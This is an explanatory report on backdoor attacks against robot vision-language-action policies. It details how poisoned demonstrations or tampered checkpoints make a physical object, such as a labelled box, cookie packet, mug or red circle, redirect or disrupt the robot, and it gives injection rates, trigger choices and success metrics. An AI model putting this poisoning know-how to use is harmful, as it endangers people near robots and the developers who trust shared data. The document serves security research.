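# Physical objects as backdoor triggers in robot policies

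## What is a physically triggered behavior in a robot policy?

A physically triggered behavior is something a robot does only when a particular object or marking is in view of its camera. The robot works normally otherwise, so a test without the trigger won't reveal the behavior. The robot runs a visuomotor policy, a learned function from camera images (and often joint positions) to movements. Someone may have trained the behavior into the policy on purpose, which makes it a backdoor, or the policy may have learned it from a coincidence in its training data.

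*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from simulation. A robot arm was told to pick up the alphabet soup and put it in a basket, and it did. When a packet of cookies was also on the table, the arm responded to the same instruction by picking up the cookies and setting them down on the right-hand side. In the main experiments, the extra object was a box with a toxic-warning label. Nothing was wrong with the arm, the camera or the instruction. The policy had learned the behavior from a small share of its training recordings, which showed the arm going for the extra object whenever it was present.

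### Learning from demonstrations

Policies of this kind learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements, and one such recording is a demonstration. The simplest training method, behavioral cloning, treats every moment of every demonstration as a worked exercise: given what the robot sensed, output what the person did. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write the objective as a sum over tasks. For a single task $T$ it comes down to

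$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};T),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has sensed up to time $t$, $a_t$ is the person's action at that moment, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for disagreement.

This formula has no term for the reason behind the person's action. If the person reached left whenever a red mug was on the table, a policy that reaches left when the mug is in view gets a low penalty, even if the mug had nothing to do with the task. Policies learn both planted and accidental triggers this way.

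Behavioral cloning is known to suffer from compounding error, in which small deviations add up over a task until the robot is in a situation that no demonstration covered (*Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget*, 2026). *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with action chunking. The policy predicts a short run of future movements at once, so it makes fewer separate decisions and has fewer chances to drift. Chunking also means that a single observation containing a trigger can determine what the robot does for some time afterwards.

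### From images and words to movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a visuomotor policy that also takes an instruction in words. Developers make one by training a vision-language model further on robot demonstrations. The vision-language model has already learned from web images and text to connect pictures with language.

*OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open model with the usual construction. A vision encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a visual token. A much smaller network, the projector, maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model, a Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, processes the image and the instruction as one sequence. A box on the table is therefore represented in much the same form as the instruction, as vectors in that sequence.

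The policy outputs a movement as seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA, a token-predicting model, divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and predicts a bin as if it were the next word of a text. Its developers made room for the bins in the vocabulary by overwriting the 256 tokens that Llama uses least.

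Flow-matching models work differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, attach a separate set of weights, the action expert, to a vision-language model. The action expert starts from a chunk of pure random noise and turns it into a movement in small steps:

$$\mathbf{A}^{s+\delta}=\mathbf{A}^{s}+\delta\,\mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{s},\mathbf{o})$$

Here $\mathbf{A}^0$ is the noise, $\mathbf{A}^1$ is the finished chunk, and $\mathbf{o}$ stands for the camera images, the instruction and the joint angles. The network outputs $\mathbf{v}_\theta$, the direction in which to shift the whole chunk at each step. It learns these directions from demonstrated chunks mixed with noise in varying proportions. Black and colleagues use ten steps ($\delta=0.1$) and chunks of 50 actions, which last one second at their top rate of 50 actions per second. By comparison, OpenVLA makes about six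 predictions per second on a consumer graphics card.

A token-predicting model chooses each number from a fixed set, while a flow-matching model generates a continuous stretch of motion as a whole. Later designs make this distinction less clear. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an OpenVLA variant that predicts all its action tokens in one pass, or drops the tokens and outputs the numbers directly. The model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains on action tokens and flow matching together. *CogACT2* (2026) keeps flow matching, with chunks of 30 actions, but its network predicts the clean chunk instead of a direction. Attack research has not kept up with these designs. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed existing attacks and found that researchers had tried most of them only on OpenVLA and only in simulation.

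### The two conditions for a backdoor

Zhou and colleagues define a backdoored policy $F'$ by two conditions that must hold together. In terms of probabilities they read

$$\Pr\big[F'(V,L)\neq A\big]\le\sigma\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\big[F'(V\oplus\tau,\,L)=A_{\text{adv}}\big]\ge\gamma$$

$V$ is what the camera records during a task, $L$ is the instruction, and $A$ is the correct course of action. $V\oplus\tau$ is the same scene with the trigger $\tau$ in it, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is what the attacker wants the robot to do. The first condition caps the error rate on clean inputs at $\sigma$. The second requires the robot to follow the attacker's behavior on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of triggered inputs.

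The equals signs have to be read loosely, because a robot can put soup in a basket along many slightly different paths and, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a set of demonstrations contains no single correct one. In practice, "$\neq A$" means that the robot failed its task, and "$=A_{\text{adv}}$" means that it did what the attacker wanted. There is no agreed value for $\sigma$ or $\gamma$, so whether a weak attack counts as a backdoor depends partly on the thresholds its evaluators choose.

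As written, the second condition describes a targeted attack, which makes the robot carry out a behavior the attacker chose. An untargeted attack only has to make the robot fail, and *BadVLA* (2025) is the best-known example for VLA models. A word in the instruction or a particular pose of the robot can also be a trigger, but this report is about triggers the camera sees.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

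To plant a physical trigger, an attacker first chooses a real object and then gets the policy to respond to it. The object appears in the training data, and later somebody places it in front of the robot. Placing the object requires no technical skill or access to the robot's software.

An attacker needs much more access to use a patch edited into the image than to use a physical object. The patch is a block of altered pixels inserted after the camera has taken the picture. As Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, this requires access to the image-processing software while the system is running. Papers often report results for both kinds of trigger. *BadVLA* tests a synthetic pixel block alongside a red mug and a red stick. The success rates are close, but an attacker could use the mug or stick by placing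 it in the camera's view, without breaking into the robot.

A spurious cue is a feature that the policy relies on because it happened to coincide with certain actions in training, without anyone planting it. This might happen if whoever recorded the drawer-opening demonstrations always left a coffee cup beside the cabinet. The two conditions above do not distinguish a spurious cue from an attack, because they describe only how a policy behaves, not whether anyone intended the behavior.

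Finally, an adversarial object disrupts a policy that nobody has tampered with. The attacker uses a computer to search for a pattern that causes the network to make errors, prints it, and puts it in the scene. The pattern depends on the network, so the attacker has little control over how it looks, and it may not work on another network. In simulated tests by Li and colleagues, one such patch attack made OpenVLA fail every task but made a different model, SpatialVLA, fail only 39% of them. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, can be any object the policy can see. Li and colleagues also argue that backdoors suit targeted attacks better, since poisoned training can teach the robot a new action.

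### From stop signs to T-shirts

Backdoor attacks on robots grew out of attacks on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained detectors of American traffic signs on data that included altered images of stop signs. Each altered image showed a stop sign marked with a small yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, and was labeled "speed limit". The resulting networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed lim signs. The network trained with the yellow square averaged 89.3% accuracy on unmarked signs, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without altered images, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

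Gu and colleagues trained their network on images with digitally added triggers. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a response learned from edited images could carry over to a physical object, though a single photograph provides little evidence about the effects of distance, angle or weather.

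Wenger and colleagues tested physical triggers in face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers wearing seven everyday items, and trained networks to identify anyone wearing a given item as a person of the attacker's choosing. On one standard network, with poisoned pictures making up a quarter of the training set, six of the items (stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape and a bandana) worked at least 98% of the time. Earrings worked only 69% of the time, which the researchers attributed to their position at the edge of the face, since these networks rely mostly on the middle. An attacker can therefore use almost any object, as long as it appears in the part of the image the network relies on.

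Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, put a backdoor in systems that detect people rather than identify them. Their trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. In the training images, they drew boxes around everyone except the person wearing the shirt, and the trained detectors then overlooked the wearer. The shirt worked nearly always across 19 videos shot indoors and outdoors, with distance and lighting affecting the results most. Other researchers have since tried to infer the trigger object from the backdoored network. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, had the right accessory among their top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

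A robot policy is harder to attack than an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture. The policy acts repeatedly, often for hundreds of steps, and every movement changes the next picture. A targeted attack has to keep working throughout the task, including when the gripper must close on the intended object.

### Who could plant a trigger

A dataset contributor has the least power. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of demonstrations but knows nothing about the model and has no control over its training. Such an attacker has many opportunities, because robot data is scarce and developers pool it. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a community collection of more than 70 datasets. Its developers selected among these for a compatible camera view and type of arm, and for a good balance of scenes and tasks. A neatly recorded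 demonstration of an arm picking up the wrong object would meet those criteria. Developers continue to pool data, and *CogACT2* combines sources that range in size from about 4,000 to nearly 950,000 recordings.

A checkpoint publisher releases a finished set of weights for others to download, and so controls everything that went into them, including the data, the training objective, and even individual weights set by hand. The publisher can't control the further training that most users will do on their own demonstrations. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives further training by retraining the last layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones, so the backdoor was much weaker but still had some effect.

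A fine-tuning service is an intermediate case. The customer supplies data and chooses a model, and the service returns trained weights. *BadVLA* assumes that an attacker in the service's position has full knowledge of the model and can add training samples, rewrite the objective or change the optimization, but cannot alter the architecture or interfere once the robot is in use. The customer can reject the model if it performs poorly on test data the service has never seen, but a well-made backdoor meets the first condition of the definition and therefore passes this test.

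In all three cases, somebody has to bring the object to the robot unless it already appears in the robot's surroundings. Ma and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with a backdoor that makes it ignore anyone in a certain company's uniform. Employees would trigger the backdoor themselves when they wore the uniform to work. A common object is a convenient trigger because it often appears without the attacker's help, but this also makes it risky for the attacker, since it may set off the backdoor during routine testing.

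### LIBERO

Most of the experiments on robot policies run on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu and colleagues designed it to study how robots learn one task after another without forgetting earlier ones, and VLA researchers adopted it as a general test. It includes 50 human demonstrations per task, and the simulator checks whether the goal is met, for example whether the soup is in the basket.

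VLA papers use four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but it must choose between two identical bowls by their position. In LIBERO-Object, it picks up a different item in each task, including the soup. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes only what the robot should do with them, so only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. The fourth suite, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, has longer tasks, which Liu and colleagues originally published as part of a set of 100. It is by far the hardest of the four suites for OpenVLA.

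### Why one policy has several attack success rates

Every paper in this field reports an attack success rate, but papers define it differently. The simplest definition is the share of triggered rollouts (attempts at a task) in which the robot fails. Li and colleagues warn that this counts failures that would have happened anyway. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, for example, an untouched OpenVLA completed 53.7% of its LIBERO-Long rollouts, so a trigger with no effect would have a 46.3% success rate by this definition.

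*BadVLA* corrects for this by comparing the backdoored policy with an honest baseline:

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\ \Big(1-\frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{B_{\text{trig}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{B_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

$S$ is the task success rate of the backdoored policy and $B$ is that of the baseline, both measured with and without the trigger. The first factor measures how much the trigger lowers performance, and the second penalizes an attack that also lowers performance without the trigger. With the red mug on LIBERO-Object, the baseline completed 98.3% of rollouts without the mug and 95.0% with it in view, while the backdoored policy completed 100% and 5%, so the formula gives 96.4%. This is a fairer measure than the plain failure rate, but it still measures only disruption, so a robot that freezes gets the same score as one that carries out the attacker's plan.

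The third measure counts only rollouts in which the robot completes the attacker's goal. It is much harder to score well on, so comparisons across papers can easily mislead. In Li and colleagues' tests on OpenVLA, the *BadVLA* attack with a mug averaged 98% at making the robot fail, while their own attack averaged 75% at making it carry out a whole prescribed sequence of actions, such as picking up some other object and putting it somewhere else.

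Zhou and colleagues scored one OpenVLA policy, with the toxic-label box as its trigger, all three ways on LIBERO-Object. The policy failed its proper task in 99.5% of triggered rollouts. The attack scored 100% by the *BadVLA* formula, partly because the poisoned policy did better than the baseline on clean rollouts (92.9% against 88.4%), which pushed the product above one, where the formula caps it. The policy put the box where the attacker wanted it in 63.1% of triggered rollouts, and in another 35.3% the arm went for the box but failed the grasp or the placement. The trigger therefore redirected the robot almost every time, and poor manipulation accounts for most of the shortfall in the last measure.

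## How can an object in a few demonstrations redirect a robot?

The box with the toxic-warning label comes from an attack that Zhou and colleagues call GoBA, short for goal-oriented backdoor attack. The attacker publishes a dataset that includes a handful of malicious recordings. In each one, a person ignores the instruction and steers the arm to pick up an extra object and set it down somewhere else. Anyone who trains a policy on that dataset installs the backdoor without knowing it.

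### The poisoned recordings

To test the attack, Zhou and colleagues made BadLIBERO, a set of poisoned demonstrations for the LIBERO tasks. Human operators followed LIBERO's own recording protocol and steered the simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for movement in three dimensions. They recorded 12 poisoned demonstrations for each of the 40 tasks. In every demonstration, the arm picks up the toxic-label box and puts it on the right-hand side of the work surface, even if the task involves no picking up. For example, one instruction on Zhou and colleagues' project page is "Open the middle drawer of the cabinet", but with the box in view, the arm moves the box and leaves the drawer alone.

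Zhou and colleagues gave every poisoned demonstration the same instruction as the clean task it imitates, because this makes the attack stealthier and the poisoned data harder to filter out.

In BadLIBERO's main set, the trigger is also the object that the arm grabs, but an attacker can separate the two. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot runs, gives a real-robot example in which an eggplant on the table made the arm pick up a knife when the instruction was to put a carrot in a pot.

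The main experiments used an injection rate of 10%. If a task has $N$ clean demonstrations and $M$ poisoned ones, the injection rate is $M/(N+M)$, so the number of poisoned demonstrations needed for a given rate is

$$M=\frac{\text{IR}\cdot N}{1-\text{IR}}$$

LIBERO has 50 clean demonstrations per task, so an attacker must add about six poisoned recordings per task ($0.1\times 50/0.9\approx 5.56$) for them to make up 10% of the data. Zhou and colleagues' procedure rounds down to five, for a true rate of 9.1%.

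Only five demonstrations per task show the attacker's behavior, but that behavior is the same in all ten tasks of a suite. The policy is therefore trained on about 50 demonstrations of somebody moving the box, as many as for any legitimate task. In effect, the attacker has added an eleventh task to the suite, triggered by the box instead of an instruction.

### Why ordinary training is enough

Behavioral cloning penalizes the policy for departing from a poisoned demonstration just as it does for a clean one. In the first second of the soup task, the arm moves toward the soup in the clean demonstrations and toward the box in the poisoned ones. The instruction is the same in both, so a policy that uses only the words can't match both groups, but one that also detects whether the box is there can.

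A small calculation shows how much the policy gains by checking. Suppose the choice at that moment is simply left or right, and 10% of the demonstrations go right. Suppose also that the penalty is cross-entropy, the usual choice for token-predicting models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the person's actual movement. A policy that ignores the box does best by giving "right" a probability of 0.1, and its average penalty is then

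$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33$$

A policy that responds to the box can bring this penalty close to zero, and training favors such a policy because it moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty. At an injection rate of 1%, the same calculation gives about 0.06, so responding to the box can lower the penalty by only roughly a sixth as much.

Flow-matching models are trained with a different penalty, but it also favors using the box to choose between the two behaviors. A model that ignored the box would learn a mixture of them and start moving in the attacker's direction in about a tenth of its attempts, whether or not the box was there.

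*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack in similar terms. The attacker inserts a visual trigger into demonstrations to create a spurious correlation, which the policy then learns through supervised learning.

The robot's own movement probably helps the attack. Once the arm has started toward the box, the next camera image looks like the next moment of a poisoned demonstration, and the policy has learned the attacker's movement for that moment too. One wrong step therefore tends to lead to another. This only works as long as the policy can physically carry out the grasp, which is where many of the failures below occur.

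### How often the arm did what the attacker wanted

Zhou and colleagues sorted triggered rollouts into three levels. At level 1, "nothing to do", the arm mostly stays where it is and the gripper touches no object. At level 2, "try to do", the gripper makes contact with the attacker's chosen object but fails either to pick it up or to put it in the right place. At level 3, "success to do", the robot completes the attacker's whole goal.

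Every result is the average of three runs. The table gives clean success rates for an untouched baseline and the poisoned policy, followed by results for the three levels with the box in view.

| Suite | Model | Clean success, baseline | Clean success, poisoned | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | $\pi_0$ | 85.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Goal | $\pi_0$ | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
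| Object | $\pi_0$ | 98.8% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Spatial | $\pi_0$ | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 95.1% |
| Long | OpenVLA | 53.7% | 58.9% | 5.9% | 33.0% | 59.6% |
| Goal | OpenVLA | 79.2% | 80.5% | 2.4% | 40.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | OpenVLA | 88.4% | 92.9% | 0.7% | 35.3% | 63.1% |
| Spatial | OpenVLA | 84.7% | 86.0% | 1.1% | 39.7% | 57.9% |

On average, $\pi_0$ completed the attacker's goal in 97.0% of triggered rollouts and OpenVLA in 58.4%. The levels for OpenVLA add up to slightly less than 100% because they leave out rollouts in which the arm moved toward the object it was supposed to handle. On LIBERO-Goal, for instance, the trigger had no effect in 2.5% of rollouts, and the robot did its assigned task.

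The poisoned policies did slightly better than the baselines on clean rollouts in seven of the eight comparisons, but this is not evidence that poisoning helps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, list the same baseline figures and attribute them to published evaluations. If so, the poisoned and clean policies came from separate training efforts, which could easily explain differences of a few points.

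OpenVLA did much worse than $\pi_0$ for the attacker. Zhou and colleagues point to the difference between flow matching and token prediction, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't single out the cause. In the other suites, as in LIBERO-Object, the arm went for the box and fumbled, and most of OpenVLA's shortfall is at level 2. General clumsiness explains only part of this, since on LIBERO-Object the policy completed its proper tasks far more often than the attacker's. Its 50 or so examples of grasping the box were scattered over ten scenes, which may also have contributed.

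The redirection also works on a third model. *TMT* reports results for a rebuilt version of GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous movements. On the suite of long tasks, that policy succeeded in 95.0% of rollouts without the trigger and 0.4% with it.

### How few demonstrations are enough

Zhou and colleagues report results for lower injection rates in an appendix. At 10%, the poisoned policy reached the attacker's full goal in 84.9% of triggered rollouts. At 2%, or one poisoned demonstration per task, it reached that goal in 66.5% of triggered rollouts and failed its proper task in 99.6%. At 1%, those rates fell to 22.9% and 56.9%. Clean success stayed between 88.6% and 91.2% throughout.

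The 84.9% figure doesn't match any of the main results on either model, and Zhou and colleagues don't name the trigger object used in this test. The trend from 10% down to 1% is therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

At 1% there were only five poisoned demonstrations for ten tasks, so half of the tasks had none. Zhou and colleagues found that the trigger worked only in tasks for which the policy had seen a poisoned demonstration. The policy had learned something closer to "if the box is there and the instruction is the one about the soup, pick up the box" than to a general rule such as "if the box is there, pick it up". An attacker with so few recordings would have to guess which tasks the robot would be doing.

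Huang and colleagues got a different result when they rebuilt GoBA at a 1% poisoning rate on four models, as a baseline for their own attack. The robot had to pick up an extra object and leave it resting stably at a set destination. Averaged over the four suites, it did this in 7.7% of triggered rollouts with OpenVLA, 17.2% with OpenVLA-OFT, 13.3% with $\pi_0$ and 13.9% with $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor of $\pi_0$, all even lower than the 22.9% above. Yet when Huang and colleagues broke the LIBERO-Spatial rollouts into stages, they found that the gripper nearly always came within eight centimeters of the trigger object. This happened in all ten tasks, although the five poisoned demonstrations came from only five of them.

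So in their experiment the response spread to tasks without a poisoned demonstration. The models, the suite or the choice of object could explain the disagreement, but neither group tested what makes a response spread. With OpenVLA-OFT, the share of rollouts still on track for the attack fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and letting go of it. From five recordings, the policy had learned where to move the arm and often how to pick up the object, but not how to finish the task.

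Huang and colleagues also measured clean success rates 4.4 to 15.7 percentage points below the published baselines. Zhou and colleagues saw no such loss with ten times as much poisoned data, so the way Huang and colleagues trained the comparison models is a more likely cause than the five recordings. Huang and colleagues were also proposing a rival attack, so they had little reason to tune the older one carefully.

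### What makes a good trigger

Zhou and colleagues then varied the trigger, using OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object at a 10% injection rate. They replaced the box with a packet of cookies, which is not in the original suite, and changed one thing at a time.

The attacker's goal can differ from the proper task in what the arm picks up, where it puts it, or both. When both differed, the robot completed the attacker's goal in 62.3% of triggered rollouts. When only the object differed, and the arm had to put the trigger object, the cookies, in the usual basket, the rate was 60.1%. When only the destination differed, and the arm had to put the usual object, the soup, in a new place with the cookies serving only as a signal, the rate fell to 49.3%, and the gripper touched nothing in 29.6% of rollouts. One possible reason this signal-only version is harder to learn is that the policy must handle the soup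 as usual and then take it somewhere new because of an object it never touches, whereas a policy that fetches the cookies can steer by them.

The packet's original printed wrapper gave the 62.3% just mentioned. A plain black wrapper gave 66.7%, random colored noise 73.1% and plain white 77.3%. All four packets had the same shape, so surface appearance alone shifted the result by up to 15 percentage points.

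Zhou and colleagues also trained policies with one wrapper and tested them with another. A policy trained on the printed wrapper completed the attacker's goal 56.5% of the time when shown the noise wrapper, and a policy trained on noise responded to the printed wrapper 48.2% of the time. The plain wrappers didn't substitute for others. A policy that recognized the packet by its shape would have responded to all four wrappers. Print and noise are both busy, high-contrast patterns, so the policies may have learned to respond to that kind of pattern, although nobody tested this directly.

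**Size.** For this test the researchers used the signal-only version of the attack, so that a packet too small or too large to grasp couldn't distort the result. They tried packets with 0.1%, 12.5% and 337.5% of the original volume, which means a tenth, half and one and a half times the original length on each side. The attacker's goal succeeded in 52.0%, 54.9% and 47.7% of rollouts respectively, compared with 49.3% for the original size. A packet a tenth as long works about as well as the full one. (Zhou and colleagues nonetheless call the 49.3% an unsuccessful attack and the 52.0% a successful one.)

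The small effect of size holds only if the packet is the same size in training and in use. Policies trained on one size did not respond to the others, except that the original packet also triggered a policy trained on the largest one, with a 47.9% success rate for the attacker. So the policies had learned the size along with the object. The poisoned demonstrations never showed the packet at another size, and the training penalty does not discourage an unnecessarily narrow rule. In practice, an attacker has to bring a packet of the right size, and a tester who uses a similar but smaller packet may see nothing wrong with the robot's behavior.

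**Ease of grasping.** While recording, the operators found mugs easiest to pick up and knives hardest. The policies had the same trouble. With a knife as the trigger, the attack fully succeeded in only 25.6% of rollouts, but in another 59.0% the arm went for the knife and failed. A knife therefore works well as a trigger if the attacker only wants to distract the robot, rather than make it carry out a plan.

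The most informative test put extra packets on the table. A second packet some distance from the first lowered the full-goal rate from 62.3% to 55.0%, and a third packet close to the original lowered it to 27.2%. The copies disrupted the attacker's plan, but the robot still failed the user's task 95.5% of the time in both cases.

In replays of the failed attempts with two packets, the arm sometimes swung back and forth between them. With three, it often grasped the original packet and then stood still until time ran out. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the neighboring packet misled the policy into treating the cookies as still on the table, so it never moved on to placing them. This fits OpenVLA's design. The model chooses each movement from the current image and keeps no record of what it has already done, so it must infer its progress from the scene. The behavior the attacker implanted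 seems to consist of many small links between what the camera shows and how to move next, and a stray packet in the wrong spot can interrupt the sequence.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at attention maps, which show how strongly the network links a word to each part of the image. In an untouched OpenVLA, attention for the word "soup" did not shift toward the cookies when they were on the table. In the backdoored model, it shifted to the cookies and stayed there even after the gripper dropped the packet. In one rollout where the attack failed, attention was at first split between the soup and the cookies, then faded from the cookies as the gripper moved toward the soup. A few selected maps can't prove that the shift causes the behavior, but they are consistent with the rollouts, in which the trigger takes over the role that the instruction gave to another object.

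### Attaching a single action to a cue

GoBA has to teach the robot a complete task, and most of its failures come from the later steps. An attacker who only wants the robot to do one simple thing at the wrong moment has far less to teach it. In *TabVLA*, an attack later renamed DropVLA, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made a robot open its gripper when a cue appeared, so that it dropped whatever it was carrying. They counted an attack as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the cue.

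In one experiment, researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. They altered a few existing demonstrations instead of recording new ones, adding a cue wherever the gripper was closed and changing the recorded gripper command from closed to open. They left the rest of each movement unchanged. The visual cue was a small red circle in the top-left corner of the camera image, and the textual cue was the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction. Because the circle was added to the image and was not an object in the scene, the results with it do not directly test physical triggers.

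The table shows how often the gripper opened in time, averaged over three training runs, for different shares of altered demonstrations.

| Demonstrations altered | Circle only | Word only | Circle and word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% | 98.2% |

Without the trigger, the robot succeeded at least 95.5% of the time in every condition. At a poisoning rate of 0.31%, only one or two of the suite's 500 demonstrations were poisoned, but the circle still activated the backdoor almost every time.

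The word's effect was all-or-nothing across runs, which the averages don't show. Xu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 57 points at 1.25%, which is possible with three runs only if the word worked nearly always in two and hardly ever in the third. At 0.31%, it worked in one run out of three. When a policy had learned both cues together, removing the word made no difference, but removing the circle reduced the success rate to 1%.

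DropVLA can work with so few recordings because the policy can already open its gripper. It has to learn only when to do so, and each altered recording contains many examples of when to open it. GoBA's poisoned demonstrations must also teach the policy to grasp an object, move it along a path and place it. This fits the results at 1%, where the arm reached for the object far more reliably than it completed the whole sequence.

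A single action is also easier to carry over to new tasks. Xu and colleagues took policies trained on LIBERO-Spatial and ran them on LIBERO-Goal without further training. The circle opened the gripper in 96% of the rollouts in which the robot got hold of an object, whereas the word did so in fewer than 1%. The circle looks the same in every scene, but the new tasks come with new instructions, and a word that the policy has seen only at the end of sentences about bowls and plates may have little effect there.

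Changing the circle to a triangle, doubling its size or fading it to 20% opacity had no effect on the success rate. The cookie packets, by contrast, mostly had to be the size the policy had seen in training. However, when Xu and colleagues moved the circle to the center of the image, the policy trained on the circle alone responded in only 0.5% of rollouts. It still responded in 85.5% when the circle was in the bottom-right corner.

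This seriously limits the use of real objects as triggers, because an object's position in the image shifts whenever the camera moves relative to it. Xu and colleagues tested a blue cube as the trigger on a real arm, with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. The cube triggered the gripper to open in 20% of 200 attempts.

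## What changes when the attacker controls the training?

An attacker who slips recordings into a dataset can't control how the developer trains on them. A checkpoint publisher runs the training, and so can change one part of the network at a time and test the result before releasing it. OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and similar models are open, so the publisher can start from the same weights as everybody else. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who passes off the tampered copy as an improved version of the model.

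### Training in two phases

The *BadVLA* attack never trains the policy on wrong movements. In the first phase, the attacker trains only the vision part of the network, which turns images into the feature vectors that the rest of the policy uses. The training objective keeps the features of ordinary images close to those from an unaltered copy of the model, and pushes the features of images with the trigger away from those of ordinary images. This phase uses images and instructions but no actions. In the second phase, the attacker freezes the vision part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations in the usual way.

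The policy learns to act only on the features that clean images produce. When the trigger comes into view, the features fall outside the range it was trained on, and the robot moves more or less arbitrarily. Both phases are necessary. When the researchers left out the push that separates triggered images from clean ones, the attack success rate fell to 1.2%. Without the second phase, the robot completed no tasks, whether or not the trigger was present.

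The attack success rate on OpenVLA, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, was 98.3% for a synthetic pixel block, 97.8% for a red mug and 96.1% for a red stick, by the paper's own formula. The backdoored policies completed at least 93.3% of clean rollouts in every suite and at most 5% of triggered ones. Moving the pixel block between the center and two corners of the image made little difference, whereas DropVLA's red circle had almost no effect in the center.

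Other groups' results with the attack vary more. Huang and colleagues rebuilt it with a 1% limit on poisoned data. OpenVLA then failed 91.2% of triggered rollouts, but $\pi_{0.5}$ failed only 66.7%. (Untouched, the two models failed 32.3% and 5.9%.)

Under BadVLA, the robot pursues no goal when it fails, because neither training phase includes an example of what to do when the trigger is present. In *BadVLA*'s recordings, the arm sets off normally, then drifts from its path and misses the grasp. *TMT* shows two attacks on the same task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects without heading for anything in particular, while under GoBA it picks up the trigger box and carries it off.

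### Why simple poisoning failed in one paper and worked in others

*BadVLA* also tested plain data poisoning as a baseline, which scored 0% with every trigger in every suite. The paper describes traditional poisoning as ineffective or inapplicable for VLA models. But Zhou and colleagues used only extra recordings to make $\pi_0$ complete the attacker's task in 97% of triggered rollouts.

Zhou and colleagues' poisoned recordings all showed one sensible task, whereas the *BadVLA* baseline paired the trigger with random actions. If each image got its own random action, there was no pattern to learn. However long it trained, a token-predicting policy could do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 256 bins, for a penalty of $\ln 256\approx 5.5$ per number. *State Backdoor* (2026), which uses the robot's own state as the trigger, offers some support for this explanation. Replacing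 its planned target movements with random ones weakened the attack and made the robot worse at its normal work.

The baseline policies scored 0% because they failed every rollout, with or without the trigger. The metric multiplies by success without the trigger, so a policy that always fails scores 0% whatever the trigger does. By the plain failure rate, the same policies would have scored 100%. The zeros therefore show that training ruined the policies, not that the policies ignored the trigger.

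Random actions may not fully explain the poor performance, because a network could in principle move randomly when it sees the trigger and work normally otherwise. *BadVLA* gives no injection rate for this baseline, so too much poisoned data could also be a cause, as could a fault in the setup.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, propose a more general cause, which they call gradient interference. A gradient tells training how to change the weights. Clean demonstrations produce one gradient, $g_c$, and poisoned demonstrations another, $g_b$. The angle between them shows whether they agree:

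$$\cos(g_c,g_b)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that both would make the same change, 0 that the changes are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed. Chen and colleagues measured about −0.4 while training an adapted version of BadVLA. They argue that the two goals conflict because the policy has to respond very differently to nearly identical images. As a result, they say, clean data drowns out the backdoor and training collapses.

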